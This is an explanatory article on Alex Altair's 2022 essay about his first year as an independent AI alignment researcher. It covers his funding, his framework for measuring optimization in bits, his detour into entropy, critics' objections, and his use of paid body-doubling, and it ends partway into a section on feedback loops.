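# Alex Altair's first year as an independent alignment researcher

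## The post and how the year came about

*My first year in AI alignment* is an essay by Alex Altair, a former software engineer who spent 2022 becoming a researcher in AI alignment. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, especially systems more capable than people. Altair published the essay on 2 January 2023 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and the risks of advanced AI. By mid-2025 it had 61 points from readers' votes and 10 comments, according to GreaterWrong, another site for reading LessWrong posts. That was a middling reception. Among posts from the four days around New Year, the most popular had 251 points and many had fewer than ten, including Thomas Kehrenberg's similar reflection, "A few thoughts on my self-study for alignment research", which had six.

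Altair wrote the post for current and prospective independent alignment researchers, who work outside a laboratory, university or institute, usually on grants or savings. He thought many of them lacked structure and information, and that a description of one person's year might help a little. He warned that, because experiences vary so much, his own would show readers more about the spread than about the average. He had reason to warn them, since he goes on to name several ways in which he is unusual, including a lifelong attention problem and an indifference to whether other people can see the point of his work.

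The essay, about a seven-minute read, opens with Altair's background and his changing plans over the year. He then says he was held back by trouble finding enough hours of concentrated work, having nobody to work with, and getting almost no feedback on his results. Next he lists what drew him into the field. In a long section headed "Things I don't know", he asks how good he is at mathematics, how much more of it to learn, whether to study machine learning, how bad an idea it is to work alone, and whether his main project of the year was worth anything. He answers none of these questions with confidence. He ends by asking others to write up their own years.

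### The field he was joining

Much alignment research is motivated by the worry that a sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Altair holds a version of this worry. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, which he wrote later, after more work, he called himself severely concerned about such outcomes, though nowhere near certain of them. Many people who do technical work in response to the worry train, test and look inside existing machine-learning systems. Altair prefers theory, specifically agent foundations, which is the search for a mathematical account of what agents are and how they behave. An agent, in this sense, is roughly something that has a model of its world and acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

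Altair compares the goal to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about how objects move, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which identifies step-by-step procedures with what a simple formal machine can do and so let people work out the limits of computing. Nobody has an equivalent for agents. With one, researchers could reason from general principles about how a powerful AI system would act and how to build it safely. Altair thinks theory matters more here than in most sciences because people may get only one chance to build such a system and have it turn out well. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a discussion among researchers in the area, defines agent foundations broadly, to include conceptual as well as formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. An older, narrower usage centres on decision theory and logic, the specialities of the Machine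 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

In *About this wiki*, a guide he wrote for the research group he later founded, Altair calls agent foundations pre-paradigmatic. The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn's work on the history of science and describes a field whose researchers do not yet agree on its basic objects, methods or standards of success. Confusion is normal in such a field, and much of the work is deconfusion, alignment researchers' term for coming to understand a concept clearly enough to define it and reason with it. A newcomer with undergraduate mathematics can therefore reach an open question within weeks, as Altair did, and then struggle to find anyone who can tell whether the answer is any good.

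Independent research was a common way into alignment in 2022, partly because there were few alternatives. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the 327 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a major supporter of independent alignment researchers, made between January 2022 and April 2023. The stipends ranged from $1,000 for three months of study to $220,000 for a year of research. In the same report, Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, recalls how few openings junior researchers had when SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that paired them with established mentors, began. Before then, many people found a mentor by cold email or at a conference. Thomas Larsen, another manager, encouraged one applicant to try for a job at a safety organisation because he thought people generally get more done inside one than on their own. Such jobs were scarce, and a commenter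 under Altair's post had become independent for that reason, after several unsuccessful applications to join a team. Altair had less regret about working independently. He already had more ideas than he could investigate, so the thought of someone giving him a research problem felt "bizarre" to him.

### From the Recurse Center to December

Altair knew about the subject long before he made a career of it. He had been part of the rationalist community, the loose movement around LessWrong, since 2010. He accepted the case for existential risk from AI almost as soon as he read it in "the Sequences", the essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky from which the forum grew. He tried to do something useful about it at the time but, by his own account, got little done. *Contributors*, the biographies page of his later group, Dovetail, describes him as a former MIRI fellow. It gives no date for the fellowship,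 so this may or may not have been part of that first attempt.

At college he majored in mathematics and physics, took most of the required courses, and dropped out twice. He was a well above average student, though he guesses he was about average for the rationalist community. He writes that his attention problem kept him from doing research, so he went into software engineering. He found that work a struggle too, but it was manageable and paid a stable living. He did almost no mathematics in those years but still thought of himself as theoretically inclined.

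At the start of 2022 he had just finished a stay at the Recurse Center, a self-directed retreat for programmers, and expected to go back to engineering. First he took AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), an introductory reading course on alignment. He was glad just to catch up on how the field had developed, and curious what would happen if he engaged with the material more intensely than before. He loved almost every reading and went far into the optional ones.

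For the project at the end of the course, Altair tried to work out what optimization is, that is, what it means in general for something to steer the world towards particular outcomes. He knew this was too ambitious for four weeks, but he wanted to see what would happen if he gave one research-like question his full attention for that long. He judged that he had made a lot of progress and carried on, alternating between writing up what he had and doing more research, while the material kept growing.

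After a few more months he concluded that he could do this work for the long term and wanted to. By then the optimization project was, in his words, "taking forever", and he changed how he divided his time. He spent some weeks entirely on trying to finish the project. He set aside others for the rest of a full-time researcher's job: reading about the field, other people's research programmes and the open problems, and forming his own view of which parts of the alignment problem were most critical. He also looked for his next major project and made a shortlist, but did not choose one.

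He spent much of December reviewing the project. It could easily take several more months, and he asked himself whether that made sense, whether he was wasting effort somewhere, and whether he should publish a minimal version and move on. The work had clarified his own thinking, so as one check he tried applying it to further problems in alignment to see whether it helped with them. The attempt was inconclusive, and he counted that against the work. When he published his account in January, he had still not decided how much more effort to put into the project.

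Altair changed careers gradually. He took a course, then spent four weeks on one question, then a few months more, and each stage was short enough to abandon easily. He was also between jobs, so he did not have to resign. His later writing makes the start sound a little more definite. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he dates his independent research from the beginning of 2022, when by the earlier account he still expected to return to software. The earlier account is the better guide to how tentative the start was, because he wrote it within days of the year's end.

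For readers who want to bring more people into alignment, Altair's post lists seven things that increased his involvement:

- a habit of browsing LessWrong, which he had built up slowly
- taking part in AGISF
- picking a good final project
- feeling that he was succeeding in understanding the material better
- advances in AI, which made the problem feel more urgent
- feeling that a community would support him, both with money and by exchanging ideas
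- socialising, for instance at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, or at the conference of CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and finding that he could hold his own in conversation there

Altair does not rank the seven factors, and they are one man's recollection. Only one concerns events in AI. Most of the others are about discovering that he enjoyed the work and could keep up with the people already doing it, and a short course with a project at the end is a low-commitment way to find that out. His case is weaker evidence that such a course persuades people who are new to the argument, because he had believed the basic argument for more than a decade before he enrolled.

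### Who paid for it

Altair writes almost nothing about money in the post. The sixth item in the list could mean that he had a grant, had private help, or was merely confident that he would get funding if he applied. He also paid people minimum wage to sit beside him while he worked, an expense most theorists don't have.

The LTFF's published grants answer the question only for early 2023. Bergal and colleagues list one grant under his name, $8,000 for a "research stipend to develop a framework of optimisation", which the fund decided on in February 2023, the month after his post. They do not give its length. In the same month the fund gave Liam Carroll $8,000 for six weeks of writing about a mathematical theory of learning, and Tamsin Leake $30,000 for six months of independent research focused on agent foundations. At those rates, Altair's grant would cover six or seven weeks. It could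 have helped him finish writing up the project, but it was too small to support a year like the one he had just had. The fund was paying other people far more for a year's work. In October 2022, for example, it gave Garrett Baker $96,000 for twelve months of alignment research.

It is not known how Altair supported himself in 2022. None of the fund's entries for that year names him, but this is weak evidence that he had no grant, because many recipients are anonymous and another 52, who received $1.41 million between them, asked to be left out of the fund's public reports. He may have lived on savings from his years in engineering, though he does not mention any.

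His time in MATS (formerly SERI MATS) is equally hard to date. Dovetail describes him as a former MATS scholar but doesn't give a year. His account of 2022 doesn't mention the programme and says he has no mentor, so a later year is more likely but not certain. The LTFF continued to support him. In September 2024 he posted *Work with me on agent foundations*, a notice offering $25 an hour from a new LTFF grant to someone who would do research with him.

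He had applied to the LTFF at a bad time. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 had removed a large source of funding from the field, and the LTFF had raised its standard for grants at the end of that year. Its managers estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. Applications had also risen, from about 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund was spending roughly $1 million a month, had slightly less than that in reserve, and had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the applications that met its standard.

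By 2026 the shortage had eased and the LTFF itself was closing. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its outgoing lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grant-makers now ran large programmes for technical research and career changes, and that donors were looking for ways to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Grants to individuals, among others, had also caused legal difficulty for the charity that housed the fund. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* dates the successor to August 2026. The new fund still accepts individuals, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* puts its typical grant at $10,000 to $150,000. Its founders are more interested in organisations, though. They argue in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that the field has plenty of courses, fellowships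 and training grants but too few organisations to employ people. Individuals can also apply to Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. MATS has grown into a twelve-week fellowship in Berkeley and London, after which fellows can apply for six to twelve months of further funding. A software engineer starting out in 2026 as Altair did in 2022 has more places to apply for money and a better chance of getting a mentor with it.

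## The year's project: measuring optimization

In his project, Altair tried to say precisely how processes that steer the world towards a particular kind of outcome differ from those that let it drift. People usually feel that they can recognise the difference. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), which sets out his framework, Altair imagines a detached observer watching someone read a manual, drive to a shop and come home with an oddly shaped piece of metal. This looks unremarkable until, much later, a huge quantity of corn grows nearby. The person was repairing a tractor, and even an observer who knew nothing about tractors could tell from the corn that the errands had a purpose. Evolution has no purpose or written target, but it also produces things that ordinary chemistry on the surface of a planet almost never would.

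Altair calls all of this optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside them. Altair rejects this definition as too narrow. He wanted one that didn't depend on the mechanism.

He cared about the subject because a highly capable AI would probably be the most powerful optimization process the world has seen, and building one without understanding optimization seemed reckless to him. Before committing himself, he checked that he could list some specific uses for a theory. *My research agenda in agent foundations* gives examples: a theory might let evaluators determine whether a trained model contains an optimizer, or let engineers build a powerful system whose effects stay within a chosen domain. But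 he admits that he relied mainly on a general rule of studying the fundamentals of anything that seems both important and deeply confusing.

### What he built on

The central idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky takes the outcome a mind achieved, counts the possible outcomes the mind would like at least as much, and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. A smaller fraction indicates more optimization. A base-2 logarithm converts the fraction to bits, so a one-in-a-million result comes to about 20 bits.

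Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization as a property of a whole physical system, without reference to a mind. A system is optimizing if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end points, even if someone disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a building site with its workers, who will put back a wall that somebody removes overnight. Flint identifies optimization by this robustness, whereas Yudkowsky identifies it by the improbability of the result.

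In a comment under *My first year in AI alignment*, Altair described his work as basically those two essays plus Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object), with the equations written out. He had tried the problem once before, in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), where he looked for a formula based on expected utility, a numerical score for how good the future is likely to be. He wanted constant optimization to make the score grow exponentially and the formula to give a negative answer when things got worse, but he found no natural formula that did both. He also couldn't say what the world would have been like "in the absence of" an optimizer such as evolution or a forest fire. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) called the attempt promising but inconclusive. Ten years after the 2012 attempt, he gave up utilities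 and worked with rankings alone.

### The framework

Altair starts with a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states and a rule that determines which state comes next. A state describes the entire system at one moment, so a model of a rocket also has to include the ground it takes off from. Because the rule is deterministic, each starting state has exactly one future, called its trajectory.

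He then adds a state ordering, a ranking of the states from worse to better by some criterion. Any two states must be comparable, though they may tie. The ordering doesn't have to be anyone's preference. For a ball in a crater, for example, lower positions count as better. The ordering doesn't reflect how much better one state is than another, or what a state will lead to. If the criterion is that a rock sample from another planet is safely on Earth, a sample in a working rocket on the launch pad ranks no higher than one in a rocket that has just blown up.

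The last ingredient is a prior probability for each state, which represents what someone would expect without assuming that any optimization is going on. The absolute optimization of a state x is then

A(x) = −log₂ P(all states ranked at or above x).

Each additional bit halves the probability of doing at least that well. With many finely ranked states, a state in the middle of the distribution has about one bit, and a state at the 75th percentile has two. Altair defines the relative optimization of a change from state x to state y as A(y) − A(x), with the same prior for both. It is positive when the system moves up the ordering and negative when it moves down. He expected relative optimization to be the more useful quantity because the zero point of the absolute scale is somewhat arbitrary. He compares it to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points.

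For example, three fair coins can land in eight equally likely sequences, and the criterion is to have as many heads as possible.

| Heads | Number of sequences | Probability of at least this many heads | Absolute optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8/8 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 7/8 | about 0.19 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

Someone who finds the coins showing one head and turns over the other two has done 3 − 0.19, or about 2.81, bits of optimization. Most of that, 2 bits, comes from going from two heads to three. Going from no heads to one adds only 0.19 bits, because seven in eight random throws show at least one head.

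Everyone agrees on the prior for coins, but observers can have different priors for other systems. Altair illustrates this with an invented foggy planet called Dynasys. Space probes land all over it and then roll into clusters, because the surface is covered in craters that nobody could see from above. An observer who expected the probes to stay roughly where they landed has seen something improbable. If crater floors make up a thousandth of the surface, a probe that ends up on one has about 10 bits of absolute optimization for that observer. It has almost none for an observer with a map of the craters, who would expect the probes to roll down into them.

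Later a rocket takes off from Dynasys to bring samples back to Earth. Someone who knew nothing might consider the samples equally likely to end up anywhere in the region of space containing both planets, and on that prior their arrival on Earth is an enormous feat of optimization. Someone who knew how much energy the fuel would release could rule out many of those places, and someone who also knew the launch site could restrict the possibilities to orbits passing through it. The same landing counts for fewer bits as the observer knows more. Altair accepts this dependence on the observer. The number measures surprise relative to an expectation that whoever does the measuring has to choose.

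### The detour into entropy

Partway through the project, Altair decided that he had to understand entropy properly. He found the existing explanations so poor, and so tied to particular fields, that he wrote his own. *Introduction to abstract entropy*, published in October 2022, defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to distinguish it from the other states in its set. The definition doesn't involve heat, energy or physical space.

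One way to distinguish states is to label them with strings of 0s and 1s, using the shortest strings first. The empty string can label one state, strings of length one can label two more, and strings of length two another four. Low-entropy states, the ones with short labels, are therefore rare because there are few short strings. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so a random one takes about 65 bits to specify. People who care about solving the cube would give the empty label to the solved cube and short labels to cubes a few turns away from it. Altair thinks low entropy came to be associated with order because people choose to give ordered states the short labels, and there are few enough ordered states for the short labels to cover them.

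The other way is to ask yes/no questions, as in the children's game *Guess Who?*. The best questions eliminate half of the remaining possibilities, so it takes three questions, or three bits, to pick out one card from eight. The short labels for eight cards average only 1.6 bits because the point where a label ends also carries information, which a player who receives one answer at a time doesn't get. If some cards are likelier than others, the player should try to halve the remaining probability instead of the number of cards, and the average number of bits then becomes the standard entropy of information theory.

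The question method also works for a set of states, such as "one quarter-turn away from solved". There are 12 such cubes, so the set has an entropy of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. A set's negentropy is the maximum entropy minus the set's entropy, which equals the number of halvings needed to get from all possible states down to that set. The absolute optimization of x is the negentropy of the set of all states at least as good as x, since both equal −log₂ of that set's probability. With three coins, the full set of sequences has 3 bits of entropy and the set "at least two heads" has 2, so the negentropy is 1 bit, which matches the table.

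Yudkowsky had noticed the connection in 2008 and seen why it doesn't break the second law of thermodynamics. Forcing a switch into the position that saves the world removes one bit of uncertainty about something people care about. The physical entropy has to go somewhere, but it can leave as a photon of waste heat, which doesn't matter to anyone.

Some readers of the entropy post thought Altair had the right general idea but had given the name "entropy" to the wrong part of it. In physics and information theory, the word nearly always refers to an average over many states, whereas Altair applied it to the label of a single state and called the usual quantity "average entropy". He replied that he wanted the concept to include Kolmogorov complexity, which is defined for single objects and is sometimes called "algorithmic entropy", but he was open to another name for the single-state quantity.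 The critics were right that his wording would confuse people who already knew the subject, but the optimization measure doesn't depend on that wording, because it needs only the probability of a set of states.

### Objections to the framework

A reader of the introduction draft suspected that a solar flare would count as an optimizer. Altair agreed that it probably would, in the same weak sense as a ball rolling into a basin. He answered that the dangerous AI systems will be agents, which are a special kind of optimizer, so he wanted to understand the general category first. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* also counts systems that simply settle into a resting state as optimizers, though uninteresting ones.

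A bottle cap is a harder case, because it keeps water in a tiny part of the space the water could otherwise occupy, yet hardly anyone would call it an optimizer. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair proposes to measure a trajectory against the average result from many other starting states, so that what would usually have happened anyway doesn't count as optimization. A commenter thought this missed the point, and that the cap doesn't qualify because it stops keeping the water in once its surroundings change. That is Flint's robustness test, and it seems the better answer, because a cap does make a large difference to where the water goes.

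Altair's ideas about robustness were less developed. One was to test a "glider gun", a pattern in Conway's Game of Life that repeatedly produces small moving shapes. The Game of Life is a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Altair would flip one cell at a time, run the grid for 1,000 steps and count the shapes. He expected most flips either to do nothing or to wreck the gun. He had not yet run this calculation when he wrote the draft, but said he would love to.

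A deeper difficulty is that any trajectory can look like optimization if someone picks the ordering afterwards, because they can rank whatever state the system ends in as the best and credit the system with many bits of optimization. Altair answers this in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) with an analogy to coin tosses. A fair coin has less than one chance in a million of landing heads 20 times in a row, but the same is true of every other sequence of 20 tosses. Twenty heads are suspicious because there is a simple rival explanation, a trick coin. If one coin in 10,000 always lands heads, then after 20 heads the trick coin is about 100 times as likely as the fair one. For a patternless sequence, the only rival is a coin bound to produce exactly that sequence, and the prior probability of such a coin is so small that it cancels the advantage of fitting the result perfectly.

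He uses Kolmogorov complexity to define "simple" without relying on intuition. A short program can produce 20 heads, or the binary digits of pi, but a typical random sequence has no description much shorter than itself. A final state with a short description is therefore evidence that something other than chance produced it. Yudkowsky had similarly said that describing a mind as wanting something is only worthwhile if this shortens the description of what happens next.

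Altair called the problem solved, which is fair as a reply to the paradox, since the complexity test explains why nobody should take seriously an ordering made up afterwards. But the test isn't a usable detector, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. It could also miss some optimizers, since a machine built to scramble things succeeds by reaching states with no short description. Altair also suggests checking whether the process still reaches its target in other environments, and looking inside it for sensors, a stored goal and parts that act on what it senses. Either check would give more information about a real machine than the complexity test does, though he left developing them for later.

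Other critics objected to the prior. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a May 2023 review of proposals like Altair's, Garrett Baker argued that nothing would surprise someone who knew everything, so nothing would count as an optimizer for them. Altair replied that optimization is defined as the state moving up an ordering, and that bits measure how much of it there is, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. Another participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot has done 11 bits of optimization. Watching the robot closely doesn't change that figure, because it depends on what would have happened without the robot.

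That works for a room, where you can run the experiment with and without the robot. There is no such experiment for evolution or the whole Earth, and a third commenter argued that finding the right default distribution is practically the entire problem. The same problem had stopped Altair in 2012. The 2022 framework lets users choose their own default distribution, which makes the calculation possible but leaves the result open to dispute. Altair hoped to find an objective version in which optimization means a fall in the Kolmogorov complexity of the state. In May 2023 he was still working through the mathematics.

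Mateusz Bagiński's *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares an agent that has an even chance of reaching the best or the third-best state with one that reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. Ranking the states isn't enough to determine which agent optimizes more. Altair's bits can be used to score the states, but then the answer depends on the states' prior probabilities. With eight equally likely states, the first agent averages about 2.2 bits and the second about 2.0. If the prior probabilities of the top four states are instead 1/16, 1/16, 3/8 and 1/2, the first averages 2.5 bits and the second almost 3. Bagiński also points out that anyone who adds up such scores is back to maximizing a numerical reward, so he doubts that the purely ordinal idea is much use.

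Altair had already conceded part of this. In the 2023 discussion, he wrote that agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but that gradient descent and natural selection don't make such choices, and that he had never needed utilities to understand optimization. His position is consistent for deterministic systems, the only ones he was studying. It is less helpful for AI systems that act under uncertainty, which he hoped the theory would eventually cover.

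The 2023 review looked for a measure of optimization that was as universal as Claude Shannon's measure of information and also accounted for how much better some outcomes are than others. It found none. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), presents evidence against this being a fruitful line of research. Even so, interest in the link between optimization and entropy has continued. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) classifies the ways an agent can reduce entropy in one part of the world without reducing total entropy.

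The most damaging objection is that the concept of optimization may be too broad to be useful. A commenter raised it in 2012, when Altair insisted that a forest fire was an optimization process. If almost anything qualifies, the label carries little information. In 2023, a commenter on his research agenda wrote that a large language model is an optimizer in several senses at once, and that few useful conclusions follow from saying so. Altair's general defence is that the arguments for AI being dangerous rest on intuitions about intelligence and agency, and that nobody can design a safe system from intuitions. This is a good reason to want a theory, but to show that his is the right one he would need results that follow from it, and by his own account he proved no theorems in 2022. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which he took up later, is the sort of result that could support his theory.

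### Altair's own verdict

At the end of the year Altair felt that every hour had helped clear up his own confusion, and that he could now answer any question about optimization he came across. When he explained the details to people, they didn't say that the ideas were wrong, but they didn't say they could use them either. They "kinda just go 'huh, neat'", he wrote. His own attempt to use the framework in December also failed to show clearly that it was useful. However, two readers commented that they were looking forward to more of the material. One had started a similar project because they were dissatisfied with what was available, and Altair said that hearing this helped him see how the work might be valuable.

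The entropy post was a clear success. LessWrong's *Entropy* index lists it with 78 comments and 252 points, about four times the score of his account of the year. A sequel on infinite sets of states, published in March 2023, got 76 points. In a later review of the original post, Altair said he was proud of its craftsmanship and called it a central example of what LessWrong readers want that isn't about AI. Its popularity is weak evidence about the value of the optimization project, because a clear explanation of entropy is useful to people with no interest in alignment.

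He never finished the rest, but between 26 March and 1 April 2023, soon after his LTFF grant, he released four posts with "Draft" in their titles. They received 43, 20, 23 and 9 points, according to LessWrong's *Optimization*. The introduction is nearly complete except for bracketed reminders to add links and illustrations. The others are rougher, and he warned readers that much of them would not make sense. He said he had been working on the project "for too long, and the world is moving too quickly", and he wanted people to be able to respond to his ideas while he was still having them. He added that the "really juicy content" was in other, even less developed drafts.

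By May he had stopped editing the series, but he said he was still working on the problem. He was thinking of presenting the concept in a completely different way, and he was trying to get formal results, which meant catching up on mathematics first. Dovetail still uses his vocabulary of state orderings and bits, and his proposal that "optimization power" should mean bits per unit of time. It also still lists a formal definition of an optimizing system among its core research problems.

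## Working alone: hours, company and feedback

By mid-2022 Altair had found a partial fix for his shortage of working hours. He made little effort to find people to work with, and he didn't know how anyone could get feedback on research like his, even in principle.

### Paying for company

The remedy was body-doubling, which means working alongside another person to stay on task. It is popular among people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In the comments under *My first year in AI alignment*, Altair explains that he mostly hired graduate students who had to spend the day at a computer anyway, and paid them minimum wage to do their own work beside him. He wanted socially competent ones, because he spent about 20% of the time talking his problems through with them. Programmers call this "rubber duck debugging", because explaining a problem aloud, even to a rubber duck,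 often helps the speaker notice the mistake. The students often told him that they got more done too, though being paid may have influenced what they said.

Altair said the arrangement had to be "asymmetrical" for him, and that this made partners easier to find. He didn't explain why, but a one-sided arrangement has advantages. Two people who both struggle to stay on task have to agree on their hours, and if one cancels, both lose the session. A paid companion comes when the employer needs them and can stop their own work when the employer wants to talk.

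Altair still had difficulty finding company for the whole week. "Another hour scheduled is another hour of research done", he wrote, and he wanted to schedule more than 40 hours a week. If each student could spare ten hours, he would need four or five with compatible timetables, and would have to start again whenever those changed. He said the availability of companions had become the main limit on how much research he did.

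He doesn't give the wage or the place, so any cost estimate is only illustrative. In 2022 the US federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour, and California's was $14 for small employers. Forty hours a week would have cost $290 at the federal rate or $560 at California's, before any payroll taxes. At $560 a week, the whole $8,000 grant he received in early 2023 would have covered about 14 weeks of company and left him nothing to live on. That is a lot for someone without a salary, but a small expense if he would otherwise not do the research.

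### The evidence on body-doubling

Few researchers have studied body doubling. Tan, Hegemann and Gerken (2026), in *A Roadmap of Mixed Reality Body Doubling for Adults with ADHD*, knew of only a handful of papers and master's theses on it. Popular Science's *Can 'body doubling' really help you focus?* reports that there are no large randomized trials. The psychologist Will Canu told the magazine that the evidence was anecdotal and that some people with ADHD may do worse in company. In 2022–23 he and his colleagues asked 1,600 students on seven campuses about body doubling. About 10% of the students had ADHD. They were no more likely than the others to seek company, but their main reason for wanting it, accountability, was different.

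The most encouraging experiment is in *You Are Not Alone* (Ara, Rahim and colleagues, 2025). Twelve adults with ADHD built walls of coloured bricks in virtual reality to match a pattern. Each worked for 20 minutes alone, 20 minutes beside another person's avatar, and 20 minutes beside a character they believed was an AI but which a researcher secretly controlled. The order varied, so practice doesn't explain the results. Participants placed about 8.5 correct bricks a minute alone, 10.8 with the human and 11.1 with the supposed AI. Both increases were statistically significant, but a slight rise in accuracy in company was not.

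Participants could also see a progress bar for their partner's wall, and some said the competition made them go faster. The experiment therefore tested competition as well as company. Altair's students were working on something unrelated to his research, so he had nothing to compete with them on.

Other experiments found no effect. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Body Doubling for ADHD Using a Brain-Computer Interface*, Schuenke and Moore (2025) had people with and without ADHD take a reading test alone and with someone present, while a headset recorded their brain activity. Company made no significant difference to their scores, focus or calm. Ara and colleagues report that a master's thesis, *The Effects of Accountability and Body Doubling on Productivity* (Born, 2024), also found no effect in people with ADHD.

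Social facilitation, an old idea in psychology, also gives a reason for doubt. It holds that people do better in company on easy or familiar tasks and worse on difficult or new ones. O'Connell, Banga and colleagues (2024) drew on it in *Design and Evaluation of a Socially Assistive Robot Schoolwork Companion*, for which they put a small fidgeting robot in the rooms of 11 students with ADHD symptoms. Ten kept using the robot in a week when they didn't have to, which shows that they liked it but not that they learned more. If the theory is right, company should be bad for research in agent foundations, which is difficult and new.

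None of this is strong evidence against Altair's own experience. The experiments measured how well people did a set task once they had sat down to it, whereas his difficulty was in getting hours of work done at all. Schuenke and Moore themselves suspected that a test misses the main uses of body-doubling, which are starting and finishing tasks. Altair could compare it with many years of working without it, and hours are easy to count. The count doesn't show whether an hour in company was as good as an hour alone would have been, but he could lose some quality and still get more done if he wouldn't have worked those hours alone.

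*Two's a Crowd* (Pimenova, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 software engineers with ADHD, the people whose situation is closest to Altair's. Many valued the accountability of shared work sessions, but some found them daunting to arrange. One liked his teammates but didn't want to bother them or have them watch him work. Another avoided sharing sessions because an urgent call might come at any moment and disturb everyone. Altair paid someone to sit with him, so he had less reason to worry about bothering them.

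By 2026 some of these engineers were using AI coding agents as company. An agent is available at any hour, which would solve Altair's scheduling problem, and several of the engineers liked working with something that didn't judge them. But they also said it offered no real emotional support. One of Ara and colleagues' participants found even the supposed AI easy to ignore "because it's just a computer", which is a serious drawback for something meant to keep people at their desks.

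### Nobody to check the ideas

Altair had a paid student companion all day and spent a fifth of his time in conversation, or eight hours in a 40-hour week, but the students were there to listen. He had no research partners, mentors or mentees, and nobody with whom he regularly discussed his research. He thought he was missing quick sanity checks, new ideas and the opportunities that people hear about through colleagues. The lack of quick sanity checks probably hurt his work. Readers of his entropy post objected to his unusual use of the word "entropy" only after he had published it, and a colleague who knew information theory might have raised the point after reading a first draft.

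He calls the lack of company "an ongoing failure of mine" and explains that he is "just not quite extroverted enough to bother". He also says he feels "meh" about going well out of his way to make such conversations regular, though he adds that this may be a huge mistake. So he agrees with the usual advice to find collaborators but doesn't want to follow it. The benefits of a colleague are also hard to see in advance, because nobody knows which of their errors someone else would have caught. By contrast, he could see himself losing hours when he worked without a body-double, and he put money and effort into preventing that.

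Altair still had no advisers or teammates in June 2023, when he published *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He said he wrote it partly to invite criticism of his plans, and the comments include a long argument about how someone in his position could know whether he was making progress.

### Judging the work without feedback

Altair was trying to define a concept, and a poor definition doesn't fail as visibly as a program that crashes. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he explains that he studies a real-world phenomenon with almost entirely mathematical methods. Agents could be made of anything, so he doesn't need to examine any particular one. But he isn't sure which mathematical objects are the right ones to study, whereas a mathematician can check a proof about an object that everyone has agreed on. He thinks the research is harder for this reason but still necessary.

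At the end of 2022 he considered three possible signs of success: how many posts he had published, how many theorems he had proved, and whether people told him he had done a good job. He had proved no theorems, and listeners had found his ideas about optimization merely neat. He took the lack of such signs as weak evidence that his research wasn't good. But he had often heard that research is hard, that nobody should expect results, and that one should keep going.

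"Weak" is the right word for this evidence, because most good first-year researchers don't have theorems either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a year 90% of people doing poor research and 75% of those doing good research have proved nothing. Someone with no theorems who initially gave their work a 50% chance of being good should then lower that to about 45%. But the same reasoning applies the next year, and the advice to keep plugging along includes no point at which to stop.

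In his 2023 agenda, Altair compares himself to a PhD student, who would also have learned a lot and produced little after a year or so. He should have enough to write up as a paper by the end of the third year, and he hopes for a substantial body of results, even if they are negative, by the end of the sixth. This rough timetable is a better test than counting posts, since he could fail it. It is also generous to him, because a PhD student has a supervisor who can point out in the second month that a project won't work.

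For quicker checks, he tried his definitions on a collection of examples he kept, such as a ball rolling downhill and a bottle cap, and explained his ideas to other people. He reasoned that if he could never convince anyone, he might be wrong even when he no longer felt confused. He was not running experiments. He wrote that doing so at that stage "would not be an honest activity", because he would be doing it to look scientific and not because he expected to learn anything.

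He also kept a log of his time, divided into five kinds of work:

- trying to make progress on original research problems
- keeping up with progress in AI alignment
- improving his technical knowledge and skills
- interacting with other people in the field about research
- communicating his results

He usually stayed with one kind of work for a few days and reviewed the balance periodically. When he wrote the agenda, he had just spent a couple of weeks almost entirely on studying and talking to people. He said this would have made him anxious if the log hadn't shown earlier weeks spent entirely on research and writing. He didn't count socialising as work, nor planning how to work better, which he found constantly tempting. He could see from the log where his time was going, which is useful to someone without a manager, but not whether his original research had produced anything true.

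### The argument over feedback loops

One commenter on the agenda asked Altair what his feedback loops were. They suspected that agent foundations was important but worried about how anyone would know if it was making real progress. They accepted that results might take a few years, but wanted to know whether researchers could find out sooner if they were on the wrong track.

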